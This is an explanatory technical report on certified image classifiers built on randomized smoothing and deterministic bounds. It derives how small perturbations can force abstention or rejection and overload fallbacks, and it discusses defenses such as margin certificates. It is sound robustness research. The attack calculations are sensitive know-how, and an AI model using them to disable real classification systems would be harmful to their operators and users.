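# Abstention and availability attacks on certified classifiers

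## Smoothed classifiers, certificates, abstention and fallback

A certified classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into classes and can issue a certificate that no change to the input below a stated size would alter its answer. The certificate is either a proof or a statement with a bounded probability of error. Researchers developed certificates to defend against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly, often invisibly to the human eye, so that an ordinary classifier gets them wrong. Certified classifiers can also abstain, or return no class, which ordinary classifiers usually cannot do. An attacker who cannot make a certified classifier answer wrongly may still be able to make it abstain by altering its inputs or tampering with its training data.

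To classify a photograph of a stop sign, randomized smoothing, a popular certification method, might make 100 copies, add fresh random noise to each and run them all through an ordinary image classifier. If the classifier labels 80 copies "stop", 15 "yield" and 5 as other signs, the system answers "stop". A blurrier photograph might get 58 votes for "stop", 40 for "yield" and 2 for other signs. A fair coin tossed 98 times would split at least as unevenly as 58 to 40 about 9% of the time, so the lead could easily be due to the noise, and the system abstains.

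Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the method its standard form. The ordinary classifier that casts the votes is the base classifier, f. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the class that f is most likely to give under Gaussian noise:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), with ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here x is the input and ε is the noise, drawn independently for each pixel from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. σ is the same for all inputs. More noise masks larger perturbations but also destroys detail. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the smoothed classifier's accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.00.

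Except in an exact tie, g always has an answer. For a neural network, though, we can't compute the probabilities in the formula exactly. We can only estimate them from a sample, the 100 votes, and abstention is introduced to handle the uncertainty in that estimate.

### The certified radius

Write p_A for the probability that f gives the leading class on a noisy copy of x. If p_A is above one half, g returns that same class for every input closer to x than

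R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. R is the certified radius, measured in Euclidean (ℓ2) distance, the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 when p_A is 0.9 and 1.16 when p_A is 0.99. A perturbation of size 1.0 could change one pixel by 255, the full range of brightness, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each.

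The proof assumes only that the base classifier f gives the leading class with probability p_A before the attack, and it finds the worst classifier with that property. Shifting the input by δ shifts all its noisy copies by δ. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma of statistical testing, the classifier that loses the most votes under this shift has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. After the shift, it still gives the leading class with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Every other base classifier with the same p_A does at least as well.

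When there are more than two classes, the general theorem also uses the probability p_B of the runner-up, and the radius becomes (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). The shorter formula is the two-class bound, which treats all the other classes as one by setting p_B = 1 − p_A. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the general bound is tight, meaning that no method can certify a larger ball from these probabilities alone.

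### PREDICT and CERTIFY

PREDICT, one of two sampling procedures that apply the theory, returns a class or abstains. It runs n noisy copies of the input through the base classifier and keeps only the two largest vote counts, n_A and n_B. It then uses a two-sided binomial test to calculate the probability of a split at least this uneven if both classes were equally likely. If that probability is at most α, PREDICT returns the class with more votes. Otherwise it returns ABSTAIN. Cohen and colleagues usually set α to 0.001. At that setting, if 100 votes all fall on two classes, PREDICT returns the leading class only if it has at least 67 votes.

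PREDICT is guaranteed, with probability at least 1 − α, to either return g(x) or abstain. It can return a wrong class only if that class is the most common among the noisy samples and the test then accepts it, which the test does with probability at most α.

The guarantee concerns agreement with g, which may itself misclassify the photograph. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25 and n = 100, PREDICT labeled 65% of test images correctly, agreed with g on a wrong label for 23%, and abstained on the other 12%. More important for an attacker, the guarantee does not limit abstentions, so a procedure that abstained on every input would satisfy it.

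How often PREDICT abstains depends on the number of copies, n, and on the gap between the two leading classes. In the ImageNet test, the abstention rate fell from 12% at n = 100 to 4% at n = 1,000 and 1% at n = 10,000, while the time per image rose from 0.15 to 15 seconds. Abstaining at n = 100 lowered accuracy only slightly, because g misclassifies most of those images anyway. These rates are for ordinary test images. When the true probabilities of the two leading classes are 51% and 49%, PREDICT abstains about nine times in ten even with 10,000 copies. An attacker can search for a perturbation that produces such a near-tie, sometimes within the radius where g itself is robust.

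CERTIFY returns a class and a radius, or abstains. It first draws a small sample, usually 100 copies, to guess the leading class. It then draws a fresh sample, usually 100,000 copies, and counts the votes for that class. Using the same votes for both steps would bias the estimate of the leader's share upward. From the count it computes a Clopper–Pearson lower bound, a value that the true p_A exceeds with confidence 1 − α. If the bound is above one half, CERTIFY returns the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise it abstains. With probability at least 1 − α, if CERTIFY returns a class and a radius, g returns that class everywhere within the radius. Like the earlier guarantee, this one does not limit abstentions.

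Using a lower bound on p_A reduces the certified radius considerably when the sample is small. If 80 of 100 copies vote for the leading class, the bound is only about 0.65, and the radius at σ = 0.5 is about 0.2. If p_A were known to be exactly 0.8, the radius would be 0.42. The radius is limited even when all n copies agree, because the bound is then α^(1/n). This limits the radius to about 1.5σ for 100 copies and 3.8σ for 100,000.

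CERTIFY can also abstain where PREDICT answers. Suppose 45 of 100 votes go to one class, 10 to the next, and the rest are spread over many others. PREDICT compares 45 with 10 and returns the leading class, but CERTIFY abstains because that class doesn't have a majority of all the votes. Cohen and colleagues accepted this because, in their experience, most votes outside the leading class go to a single runner-up.

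### When a deterministic certifier issues no certificate

*Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts smoothing, which is probabilistic, with deterministic methods, which over-approximate the behaviour of the network itself, without noisy copies or votes. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) describes the common kind of deterministic method. The certifier starts from the whole set of permitted perturbations, for example all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 0.01. Layer by layer, it computes lower and upper bounds on the values that the network can produce from that set. The last layer gives bounds on each class's score, and the certifier issues a certificate if the predicted class's lower bound is above every other class's upper bound.

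Such bounds are conservative, so they can fail to certify a robust input. For example, if the score for "stop" lies between 2.0 and 5.0 and the score for "yield" lies between 0.5 and 2.3, the ranges overlap and the input gets no certificate. But the perturbation that lowers "stop" to 2.0 may also lower "yield", and "stop" may still score higher on every permitted image. Exact methods avoid such false negatives, but the exact problem is NP-complete, and Cohen and colleagues knew of no exact method that had scaled past networks of about 100,000 activations.

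On larger networks, a certifier can fail to certify any prediction. Lorenz and colleagues trained a network with six convolutional layers on traffic signs, using adversarial training to make it more robust, and their certifier could not certify any of its test predictions against pixel changes of 0.01. They attribute this to certifiers scaling poorly, which is plausible, but the number of missing certificates alone doesn't show whether the certifier's bounds were too loose or the network really was fragile.

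An operator can usually resolve a statistical abstention by PREDICT with more noisy copies, and a second run on the same input may give a different result anyway. A deterministic certifier gives the same result every time, so if it fails to certify a robust input, only tighter bounds, which take more computation, will change the result.

Smoothing has its own version of the problem, however, and more samples do not help. Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier on a line that returns one class on an interval around zero and another class everywhere else. They make the interval just short enough that noise centred on zero lands in it slightly less than half the time. Noise centred anywhere else lands in it less often still, so the smoothed classifier g returns the outer class at every point and no perturbation can change its prediction. The certified radius at zero can nevertheless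 be arbitrarily small, because the formula uses only the vote at zero and the radius must hold for every base classifier with that vote.

### Offline and online certification, and the fallback

An operator can run a certifier before or during deployment. In offline certification, the operator runs it on a held-out test set before deployment and reports the share of inputs certified. This share is a statistical forecast that holds only while the inputs in use resemble the test set, and an attacker can submit inputs that don't. In online certification, the certifier runs on each input as it arrives, and the system releases the model's answer only if it is certified.

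With smoothing, online certification is slow. CERTIFY took 110 seconds per ImageNet image in the original experiments. *RRISE* (2026), which replaces the sampling with a trained estimator, gives a figure of more than 1,500 GPU-hours for certifying 50,000 ImageNet images the standard way. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reduces the number of noisy copies needed by sampling in sequence, with valid confidence bounds at every step. At a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10's small images, this method needed 531 copies on average, against 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method. Some uses can tolerate the extra computation. Jin and colleagues, for example, apply smoothing to individual queries to hide details of the input from anyone who sees the answer.

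A system that certifies inputs online needs a fallback, which is what it does when it gets no certificate for an input. A car may hand control to its driver or stop, and a login system may refuse access. Other systems pass the input to a human reviewer, a slower but more precise certifier, a simpler model or a fixed rule.

The fallback can also be a second classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues, 2023) combines two smoothed classifiers, one with Gaussian noise and one with uniform noise. If one abstains, the other answers, and the pair abstains only when both do or when they disagree. *Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) uses a certified selector to send each input either to a smoothed classifier or to a more accurate network without any guarantee. If the selector can certify neither choice,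 the system answers when both models agree and abstains when they differ. In one setting, this system reached 80.0% accuracy on ImageNet, with 28.2% of test images both correctly classified and certified at radius 1.0, but many of its answers come without a certificate.

### Integrity, availability and the two kinds of "availability attack"

Computer security distinguishes integrity from availability. For a classifier, integrity means that nobody has corrupted the answers it gives, and availability means that it gives answers when users need them. Lorenz and colleagues sort fallbacks by which of the two they sacrifice. A weaker substitute model keeps answers coming, but the average quality of the system falls in proportion to the abstention rate a. Refusing, stopping or calling a human protects the quality of the answers and costs availability. For a fallback that consumes resources, the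 average cost per input is

c_total = c_model + a · c_fallback

If the model takes 5 milliseconds per input and a human reviewer takes 5 seconds, the average time per input is 55 milliseconds at an abstention rate of 1% and about 4.5 seconds at 90%. A review team staffed for the first rate cannot handle the second. An attacker who can cause forced abstention (abstention on inputs the system would otherwise have answered) can therefore overload the fallback without producing any wrong labels.

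The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines an availability breakdown as deliberate interference that disrupts the ability of others "to obtain timely and reliable access" to a system's services. Forced abstention fits that definition. NIST lists three ways to cause a breakdown: poisoning training data, poisoning model parameters, and sending queries that increase energy use or delay. Perturbing an input until the classifier abstains is not on the list, because NIST classifies input perturbation as an integrity attack, used to cause wrong predictions.

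An availability attack on a certified classifier, in the sense that matters for abstention, leaves the system with no answer to release or with a fallback it cannot sustain. In the data poisoning literature, the term usually refers to attacks that reduce accuracy. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of the field, uses "availability" for indiscriminate poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts training data so that the model misclassifies clean inputs. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) likewise defines availability attacks by their aim of lowering a model's overall test accuracy. A model poisoned in this way still answers, but so many of its answers are wrong that it is useless. This kind of attack is also easier to catch beforehand than one that targets abstention. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* points out that a user who validates a model before accepting it would notice the lost accuracy,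 so an attacker in that position has to harm availability by other means, such as "sponge" poisoning, which slows the model's predictions.

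## Forcing a smoothed classifier to abstain with a small perturbation

The certified radius R guarantees the output of the smoothed classifier g, but in use the operator runs PREDICT, which may abstain. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can therefore cause abstentions with a perturbation slightly smaller than R. The attacker chooses one after which the base classifier gives the right class on just over half of the noisy copies and a single rival on just under half. The smoothed classifier still returns the right class, so the certificate holds, but the sampled votes look like a tie and PREDICT often abstains.

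The remark is a few lines long and includes no figures. The size of the opening for this attack follows from the bound on which the certificate is based.

### Why abstention takes a smaller perturbation than a wrong answer

Write p_A(x + δ) for the probability, after the attacker has added the perturbation δ, of the class that led on the original input. The bound from the earlier proof then reads

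p_A(x + δ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

With two classes, the attacker has to bring this probability down to one half to change g's answer. To make PREDICT abstain, it is enough to bring it down to some higher value q, at which a sample of n votes usually fails the test for a clear lead. Setting the right-hand side equal to q and solving for the distance gives

d(q) = σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(q)) = R − σΦ⁻¹(q)

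No perturbation shorter than d(q) can push the probability below q. At q = 1/2 the formula gives R, because Φ⁻¹(1/2) = 0. For any q above 1/2, the distance is shorter than R by σΦ⁻¹(q). This gap depends only on the noise level σ and on PREDICT's settings n and α, so it is the same whether an input's certified radius is large or small.

With n = 100 and α = 0.001, PREDICT needs 67 votes for the leading class, and a base classifier that returns that class with probability 0.664 reaches 67 about half the time. So q is 0.664 if the attacker wants PREDICT to abstain more often than not. More classes do not raise this value, because when the leader has 67 of 100 votes, the runner-up has at most 33, and a smaller share for the runner-up only makes the lead clearer.

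### An example with σ = 0.5

Suppose a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 has p_A = 0.99 on a photograph. The certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. Since Φ⁻¹(0.664) is about 0.42, the distance for abstention is 1.16 − 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.95. Beyond 0.95, PREDICT may abstain more often than not, although g keeps its answer up to 1.16. Running CERTIFY on this photograph with 100,000 copies would typically return a radius of about 1.145, so most of the zone between 0.95 and 1.16 also lies inside the reported certificate. The figures in this example are this report's own calculations from the bound and the binomial test, not measurements.

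In the worst case that the bound allows, PREDICT abstains on about 1% of runs at a distance of 0.8, 22% at 0.9, 78% at 1.0 and 99% at 1.1. Wrong answers stay very rare over this range. At R, where the two classes are tied, PREDICT abstains on 99.9% of runs and returns the wrong class on fewer than one in 2,000. To make PREDICT return the wrong class more often than not, an attacker needs about 67 votes for the rival class. In the same worst case, that takes a distance of 1.38, about 45% more than the distance needed to force abstention.

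More noisy copies make a smaller lead statistically clear, which narrows the zone:

| Noisy copies (n) | Votes needed, two classes | PREDICT may mostly abstain beyond | Width of the zone inside R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 553 | 1.10 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | about 5,165 | 1.14 | 0.02 |
| 100,000 | about 50,520 | 1.16 | 0.007 |

The zone's width is roughly 4.1σ/√n, so halving it takes four times as many copies. Going from 100 copies to 100,000 shrinks the zone from 0.21 to under 0.01 but takes 1,000 times the compute. The first row matters most in practice, because Cohen and colleagues present prediction with few copies, which takes little compute, as an advantage of the method. An operator who certifies offline with 100,000 copies and then predicts with 100 gets a precise certificate for g but a wide zone of possible abstention.

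### Flat boundaries and neural networks

Against a linear base classifier, f(x) = sign(wᵀx + b), the attacker can achieve this worst case exactly. The decision boundary is flat and lies at a distance D = |wᵀx + b|/‖w‖ from x. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing leaves a linear classifier unchanged and that p_A = Φ(D/σ), so R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) = D. If the attacker moves the input straight towards the boundary by a distance r, the leading class's probability falls to Φ((D − r)/σ), which equals the bound. The distances in the table are therefore exact for a linear classifier, and the attacker can get the best direction from the weights w.

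The bound can be loose for a neural network. In the earlier example with an interval around zero, the winning class has its lowest share of the votes at zero, so any perturbation of that input makes PREDICT less likely to abstain.

Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, explain the looseness by curvature. For an input at distance βσ from the base classifier's boundary, they approximate the probability that a noisy copy lands on the other side as

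Φ(−β) · ∏ 1/√(1 + βκᵢ)

The κᵢ are the curvatures of the boundary in each direction along it. If the boundary is flat, every κᵢ is zero and only Φ(−β) remains, which is the linear case. If it curves away from the input, each factor is slightly below one, and a 224 × 224 colour image has more than 150,000 such factors. By my calculation, a βκᵢ of only 0.00001 in every direction would cut the rival's votes to less than half of what a flat boundary would give. For one image that Maho and colleagues attacked, the smoothed classifier's boundary lay about 4.0 beyond the network's own boundary in the direction of the attack.

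So a curved boundary can place the near-tie much further from the image than 0.95, but it cannot make the zone in front of the boundary thinner. This follows from another proof of the certified radius, given in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019), which bounds how fast the probability p_A(x) can change as x moves. For a given value p, the slope is steepest when the base classifier is a half-space, and it then equals the normal density at Φ⁻¹(p), divided by σ. The derivative of Φ⁻¹ at p is the reciprocal of that density, so the transformed vote Φ⁻¹(p_A(x)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the base classifier.

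This limit is usually applied in the defender's favour. If Φ⁻¹(p_A) starts at 2.33 and falls by at most 2 per unit of distance, it cannot reach zero before 1.16. But the limit also helps the attacker near the boundary. With two classes, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is zero on the boundary, so it lies between −0.42 and 0.42 at any point within 0.21 of it. The leading class there has at most about 66.4% of the votes, and PREDICT with 100 copies abstains at least about half the time. Every path from the right answer to a wrong one crosses such a zone, so for any two-class base classifier at these settings, an attacker reaches this rate of abstention at least 0.21 before g's answer changes. The zone is wider if the network's vote declines more slowly near the boundary than the limit allows.

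### What attacks on smoothed classifiers have measured

Salman and colleagues built an attack that lowers the vote directly, assuming the attacker has the network's weights. The attacker adds noise to the current perturbed image m times, averages the network's probability for the true class over the noisy copies, and follows the gradient that reduces this average while staying within a fixed radius of the original image. An earlier attack by Cohen and colleagues averaged the network's loss on each copy instead. Salman and colleagues argue that this looks for an adversarial example of the base classifier that survives noise, which is a different and less effective target. Their attack was weaker than an ordinary attack on the base classifier when m = 1, but it became stronger as m grew, up to about 128.

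Salman and colleagues then attacked with m = 128 and varied n, the number of copies that PREDICT uses. Accuracy under attack rose with n, which they attribute to fewer abstentions. They count an abstention as a failure, like a wrong label. The experiment supports the prediction that an attack does more damage when PREDICT uses few copies. It does not show how much of that damage is forced abstention, because some images would have led to abstention without any attack and were not counted separately. In their other experiments PREDICT used 100,000 copies by default, and at that setting the zone inside R is so thin that forced abstention should hardly affect the reported accuracy.

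Their attack also has a different aim. It lowers the true class's probability as far as the permitted distance allows, whereas an attacker who wants abstention could stop as soon as the top two classes are nearly level. Stopping there would need only a small change to the method and would give the figure that matters here, the smallest perturbation that makes a real network's smoothed classifier abstain.

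Maho and colleagues tested weaker attackers, who see only the label the system returns. They ran three black-box attacks, RayS, SurFree and HSJA, with up to 2,000 queries each on 200 ImageNet images. Their base classifiers were a standard ResNet-50, smoothed with σ = 0.05 or 0.15, and a version retrained on noisy images, smoothed with σ = 0.25. The average perturbation that produced a wrong answer was at least 30 times the certified radius.

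That gap is reassuring about wrong answers caused by such attackers, but it is weaker evidence about abstention because the tested classifier takes a simple majority vote and never abstains. The experiment also cannot separate two possible reasons for the gap. The boundary may lie far beyond the certificate, as the curvature argument suggests, or black-box attacks may fail to get close to the nearest adversarial example.

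In contrast to Salman and colleagues, they also found that all three attacks became less effective when the classifier used fewer noisy copies. The attacks use binary search to find a point on the decision boundary, and with few copies the classifier's output near the boundary changes at random between queries. This affects HSJA most directly because it estimates the boundary's direction from noisy versions of the point it has found, which may all get the same label if that point isn't close enough to the boundary. RayS depends less on finding an exact point, and using fewer copies hindered it less.

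An operator who takes this advice and runs PREDICT with few copies would widen the zone in which PREDICT abstains. The randomness should also be less of an obstacle to an attacker who wants abstention, because any point within 0.21 of the boundary will do. The attacker also learns from each abstention that a boundary is probably near. Neither group tested this.

Maho and colleagues also redefine an adversarial example for a classifier whose answers are random. A perturbed input counts as adversarial at level P if the system returns something other than g's original answer with probability at least P. For a majority vote and a level above one half, they show that the required distance exceeds R. With σ = 0.5, n = 100 and a level of 80%, it exceeds R by about 0.05, by my own arithmetic. If one applied the same definition to PREDICT and counted an abstention as "something other", the required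 distance would drop below R, and the attack would be easier.

### Dropping abstention, or training for clearer votes

A majority vote removes forced abstention, but it can turn near-ties into wrong answers. In the example above, at a distance of 1.1 from the photograph, which is inside the radius where g is certified, the true class has a probability of 55%. With 100 copies, PREDICT would abstain on 99% of runs, while a majority vote with ties broken at random would return the wrong class on about 16%. Raising α involves a milder form of the same tradeoff. At α = 0.05, PREDICT needs 61 votes instead of 67 and the zone narrows from 0.21 to 0.13, but the permitted rate of wrong classes rises from 0.1% to 5%.

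Better training of the base classifier can reduce abstention without weakening integrity in this way. Salman and colleagues trained base classifiers on adversarial examples from their own attack and compared how often CERTIFY abstains on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Among the models with the best certified accuracy at radius 1.0, theirs abstained on 5.8% of images and those of Cohen and colleagues on 29.5%. Training first on a reduced version of ImageNet lowered the rate to 3.9%. These rates were measured without an attack, but more one-sided votes also increase the certified radius R, which moves the zone outwards. If training raised p_A in the example from 0.99 to 0.999, R would grow to 1.55 and the distance for abstention to 1.33, but the zone would still be 0.21 wide.

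### Certifying a margin

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a radius within which the right class stays ahead by some margin, rather than one within which it simply stays ahead. They say that a variant of their theorem could be proved for this purpose, but they do not prove it.

For two classes, the variant is the formula d(q) from above, used as a guarantee that the right class keeps a probability of at least q within a distance of σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(q)). The operator can choose q based on the abstention rate it will accept. With 100 copies and α = 0.001, PREDICT abstains on at most 1% of runs if the right class has a probability of at least 0.767. For the photograph with p_A = 0.99, this gives a radius of 0.80, so no perturbation up to that size can force abstention on more than 1% of runs, whatever the base classifier. In practice the operator does not know p_A and would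 use the lower bound from CERTIFY, which makes the radius slightly smaller and adds a small probability that the guarantee fails.

This guarantees availability, but at σ = 0.5 and 100 copies it shrinks every radius by about 0.36. That loss is tolerable for the photograph above. For an input with p_A = 0.9, however, the ordinary certified radius of 0.64 falls to 0.28, and an input with p_A below 0.767 gets no availability guarantee. With 10,000 copies the loss is only about 0.035. The margin does not stop an attacker who can make larger changes, but the operator can see from it how large a change must be before forced abstention is to be expected, which a certificate for g alone does not show.

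### Drawing more copies when the vote is close

Since few ordinary images are near-ties, an operator might run PREDICT with 100 copies and repeat the run with 10,000 only after an abstention. With the ImageNet figures of Cohen and colleagues (0.15 seconds and 12% abstentions for the first run, 15 seconds for the second), ordinary images would take about 1.95 seconds on average. The larger run would also defeat many attacks. At a distance of 1.0 in the example above, the true class still has 63% of the votes, and with 10,000 copies PREDICT would almost always return it. But if an attacker submits only near-ties, every image goes to the second run and the average rises to about 15 seconds, which can overload the system even if no image ends in an abstention.

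A procedure that keeps drawing copies until the vote is decided would be more vulnerable. At p_A = 0.99, eleven unanimous votes satisfy PREDICT's test. At p_A = 0.51, the test needs about 27,000 copies for an even chance of an answer, and at p_A = 0.501 it needs about 2.7 million. Correcting for repeated testing would raise all these numbers. The procedure therefore needs a cap on the number of copies, and it has to abstain if the vote is still undecided at the cap. The average number of copies it draws for ordinary images is a poor guide to the number it would draw under attack.

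Adapting the number of copies to the input does not always create this weakness. In *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Chen, Li and colleagues adapt it for certification, but their rule instead gives more copies to inputs with a high p_A, because the certified radius there is very sensitive to small errors in the estimate of p_A. They estimate a range for p_A from a small sample, then look up the smallest number of copies that keeps the radius within a set tolerance of what 100,000 copies would give. In one example, the rule assigned 65,000 copies to an input with p_A = 0.99 and 35,000 to one with p_A = 0.51. On ImageNet with σ = 1.0 and a tolerance of 0.05, it cut certification time from 962 to 250 minutes.

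An attacker who pushes the vote towards a tie should therefore reduce the computation this certifier needs. To increase it, the attacker would have to make the votes more one-sided. The rule never uses more than 100,000 copies, and the ImageNet experiment averaged about 26,000, so the attacker could increase that average at most fourfold.

The saving in copies, however, comes partly from letting inputs near a tie lose their certificates. The rule allows this when an input's radius with 100,000 copies would be smaller than the tolerance. With σ = 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.05, that includes inputs with a p_A of up to about 54%. The effect on ordinary images was small. Chen and colleagues compared their rule with a fixed number of copies, keeping the average number the same. With their rule, the system answered correctly without abstaining on 54.6% of ImageNet images at σ = 0.5 and 40.6% at σ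 = 1.0, compared with 54.8% and 41.0% with the fixed number. An attacker, however, can choose to move every input into the range near a tie.

### Certificates for systems that reject uncertain inputs

PREDICT abstains because its sample is too small to separate two classes. Many systems also reject inputs for another reason, which is that the network itself reports high uncertainty, for example because its highest class probability is low. An attacker can aim at this rule too. Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, bring it into smoothing by giving the base classifier an uncertainty score and a threshold above which it declines to answer. They derive two radii:

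- Within the first, the label stays the same and the uncertainty stays low.
- Within the second, the system either keeps the same label or reports high uncertainty.

Only the first radius protects availability. Within the second, an attacker cannot obtain a confident wrong answer but may still force a rejection. On CIFAR-10, the second radius was up to 20.93% larger than the radius for models without rejection. Forced rejections may account for this increase, so it isn't necessarily a general gain in robustness.

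A smoothed classifier can have a smaller certified radius against forced abstention than against a confident wrong answer. This report's own example applies the general formula of Cohen and colleagues, with "uncertain" as an additional class. Suppose that σ = 0.5 and that 80% of the noisy copies of an image give a confident "stop", 15% are uncertain and 5% give a confident "yield". The formula guarantees that "stop" stays ahead of "uncertain" within a radius of 0.47 and ahead of "yield" within a radius of 0.62. A perturbation of size 0.5 might therefore make the system reject the image but could not make it answer "yield".

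The first kind of radius protects against the attack on the uncertainty rule, but guaranteeing that the confident label stays the most likely outcome would not by itself prevent an attacker from forcing PREDICT to abstain. At the edge of such a radius, the confident label may be only slightly ahead, and a sample of 100 votes would again look like a tie. A system that both samples votes and rejects uncertain inputs would need a radius within which the confident label stays ahead by a margin.

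## Systems that answer only when a certificate is issued

PREDICT answers whenever one class has a clear lead, however small the certified radius is. An operator who certifies online can be stricter and release an answer only if the certified radius R(x) is at least a required value r. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) contains an early version of this idea. Its method is guaranteed to detect every adversarial example up to a given size, but it may also flag some ordinary inputs.

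Suppose an attacker changes an input x by at most ε and submits the result, x′. If the system requires a certified radius r = ε and accepts x′, then the smoothed classifier g returns the same class everywhere within ε of x′, including at x. The attacker therefore cannot get an answer past the check that differs from g's answer on x, but may be able to make the check fail.

Making a system that answers only when a certificate is issued reject an input takes a much smaller perturbation than creating the near-tie that makes PREDICT abstain. If a photograph has a certified radius of 0.6 and the system requires 0.5, an attacker needs a perturbation of at least 0.6 to change g's answer, but one just over 0.1 may be enough to get the photograph rejected.

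### How far a perturbation can lower the radius

As the previous section showed, the transformed vote Φ⁻¹(p_A) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Since R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the radius itself falls by at most one unit per unit of distance:

R(x + δ) ≥ R(x) − ‖δ‖

An attack of size ε or less can therefore cut the radius by at most ε, and the system is sure to accept the attacked input if

R(x) ≥ r + ε

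When r = ε, the required radius is 2ε. The attacker can move the input ε closer to the decision boundary, and the check still requires a radius of ε at the new point. No weaker condition works for every base classifier, because with a linear classifier the radius can fall by the full length of the perturbation. With a neural network, an input that fails the condition may still pass the check under every attack.

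The thesis *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) uses a more general form of the same enlarged neighbourhood. Its analysis of classifiers that abstain depends on robustness over U⁻¹(U(x)), where U(x) is the set of permitted perturbations of x and U⁻¹(U(x)) is the set of all inputs that share a permitted perturbation with x. If U(x) is a ball of radius ε, the enlarged set is a ball of radius 2ε.

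For a deterministic certifier, the true robust radius also falls by at most ε, because the ball of radius R(x) − ε around x′ lies inside the ball of radius R(x) around x. The radius that the certifier can prove also falls by at most ε with simple interval bounds, since the bounds for a set of images are never wider than those for a larger set containing it. The provable radius may fall further if the certifier picks a new approximation for each input.

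### An example with σ = 0.5 and r = ε = 0.5

Without an attack, an input needs a radius of 0.5 to pass the check, so Φ⁻¹(p_A) must be at least 1 and p_A at least 0.84. To be guaranteed to pass under attack, it needs a radius of 1.0, so Φ⁻¹(p_A) must be at least 2 and p_A at least 0.98. The share of noisy copies that the classifier may assign to other classes shrinks from 16% to 2.3%.

Sampling makes the requirement stricter. With 100 copies, CERTIFY needs 95 votes before it reports a radius of 0.5. An input whose true radius is exactly 0.5 gets about 84 votes on average, so the system rejects it more than 99.9% of the time. For an even chance of acceptance, the true radius has to be about 0.79 with 100 copies, or about 0.507 with 100,000. The operator should add the excess over 0.5, which is 0.29 or 0.007, to r + ε.

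The largest radius that CERTIFY can report is also limited, to about 1.9 for σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies. A system that requires a radius of 1.0 and faces attacks of size 1.0 would need a certified radius of 2.0 to guarantee acceptance under attack, so it could not guarantee this for any input.

### How many images pass

Certified accuracies published by Horváth and colleagues show the effect of the condition on ImageNet. Their smoothed ResNet-50 with σ = 0.5, used on its own, classified 48.8% of test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5, and 42.2% with at least 1.0. With r = ε = 0.5, a system built on it would answer 48.8% of images correctly without an attack, but would be guaranteed to answer only 42.2% correctly under attack. An attack could therefore prevent up to 6.6 points, or about one in seven, of the correct answers. With r = ε = 0.75, the figures are 45.2% and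 34.6%, and an attack could prevent nearly one in four.

The required radius does not have to equal ε. Suppose g is right on x, and the attacker finds a point x′ of a wrong class that passes the check. The ball of radius R(x) around x contains only the right class and the ball of radius r around x′ only the wrong one. The balls cannot overlap, so x′ is at least R(x) + r away. This gives two conditions for an attack of size ε:

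- The attacker cannot obtain a wrong answer if R(x) > ε − r.
- The system still gives the right answer if R(x) ≥ ε + r.

Raising r therefore relaxes the condition for integrity and tightens the condition for availability by the same amount. For ε = 0.5, the same ResNet-50 gives these shares of test images, leaving sampling error aside:

| Required radius r | Right answer without an attack | Right label, and no attack can produce a wrong answer | Right answer whatever the attack |
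|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.6% | 51.6% | 45.2% |
| 0.5 | 48.8% | 55.4% | 42.2% |

The third column includes images that the system rejects even without an attack, which make up 6.6 of the 55.4 points at r = 0.5. The table leaves out images on which g is wrong. Some of those have large certified radii, and the system would accept them and answer wrongly with or without an attack.

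### Networks with a "not certified" class

Checking every input with 100,000 noisy copies is slow. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, built the check into the network as an additional class, written ⊥, which means "not certified". The network, called a GloRo Net, needs a bound K_i on how much the score of each class i can change per unit of distance. If j is the leading class, the score of ⊥ is

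y_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of (y_i + (K_i + K_j)r)

The term (K_i + K_j)r is the most that class i can gain on the leading class j within a distance r. If y_⊥ is higher than the leader's score, another class might overtake the leader within that distance, so the network returns ⊥.

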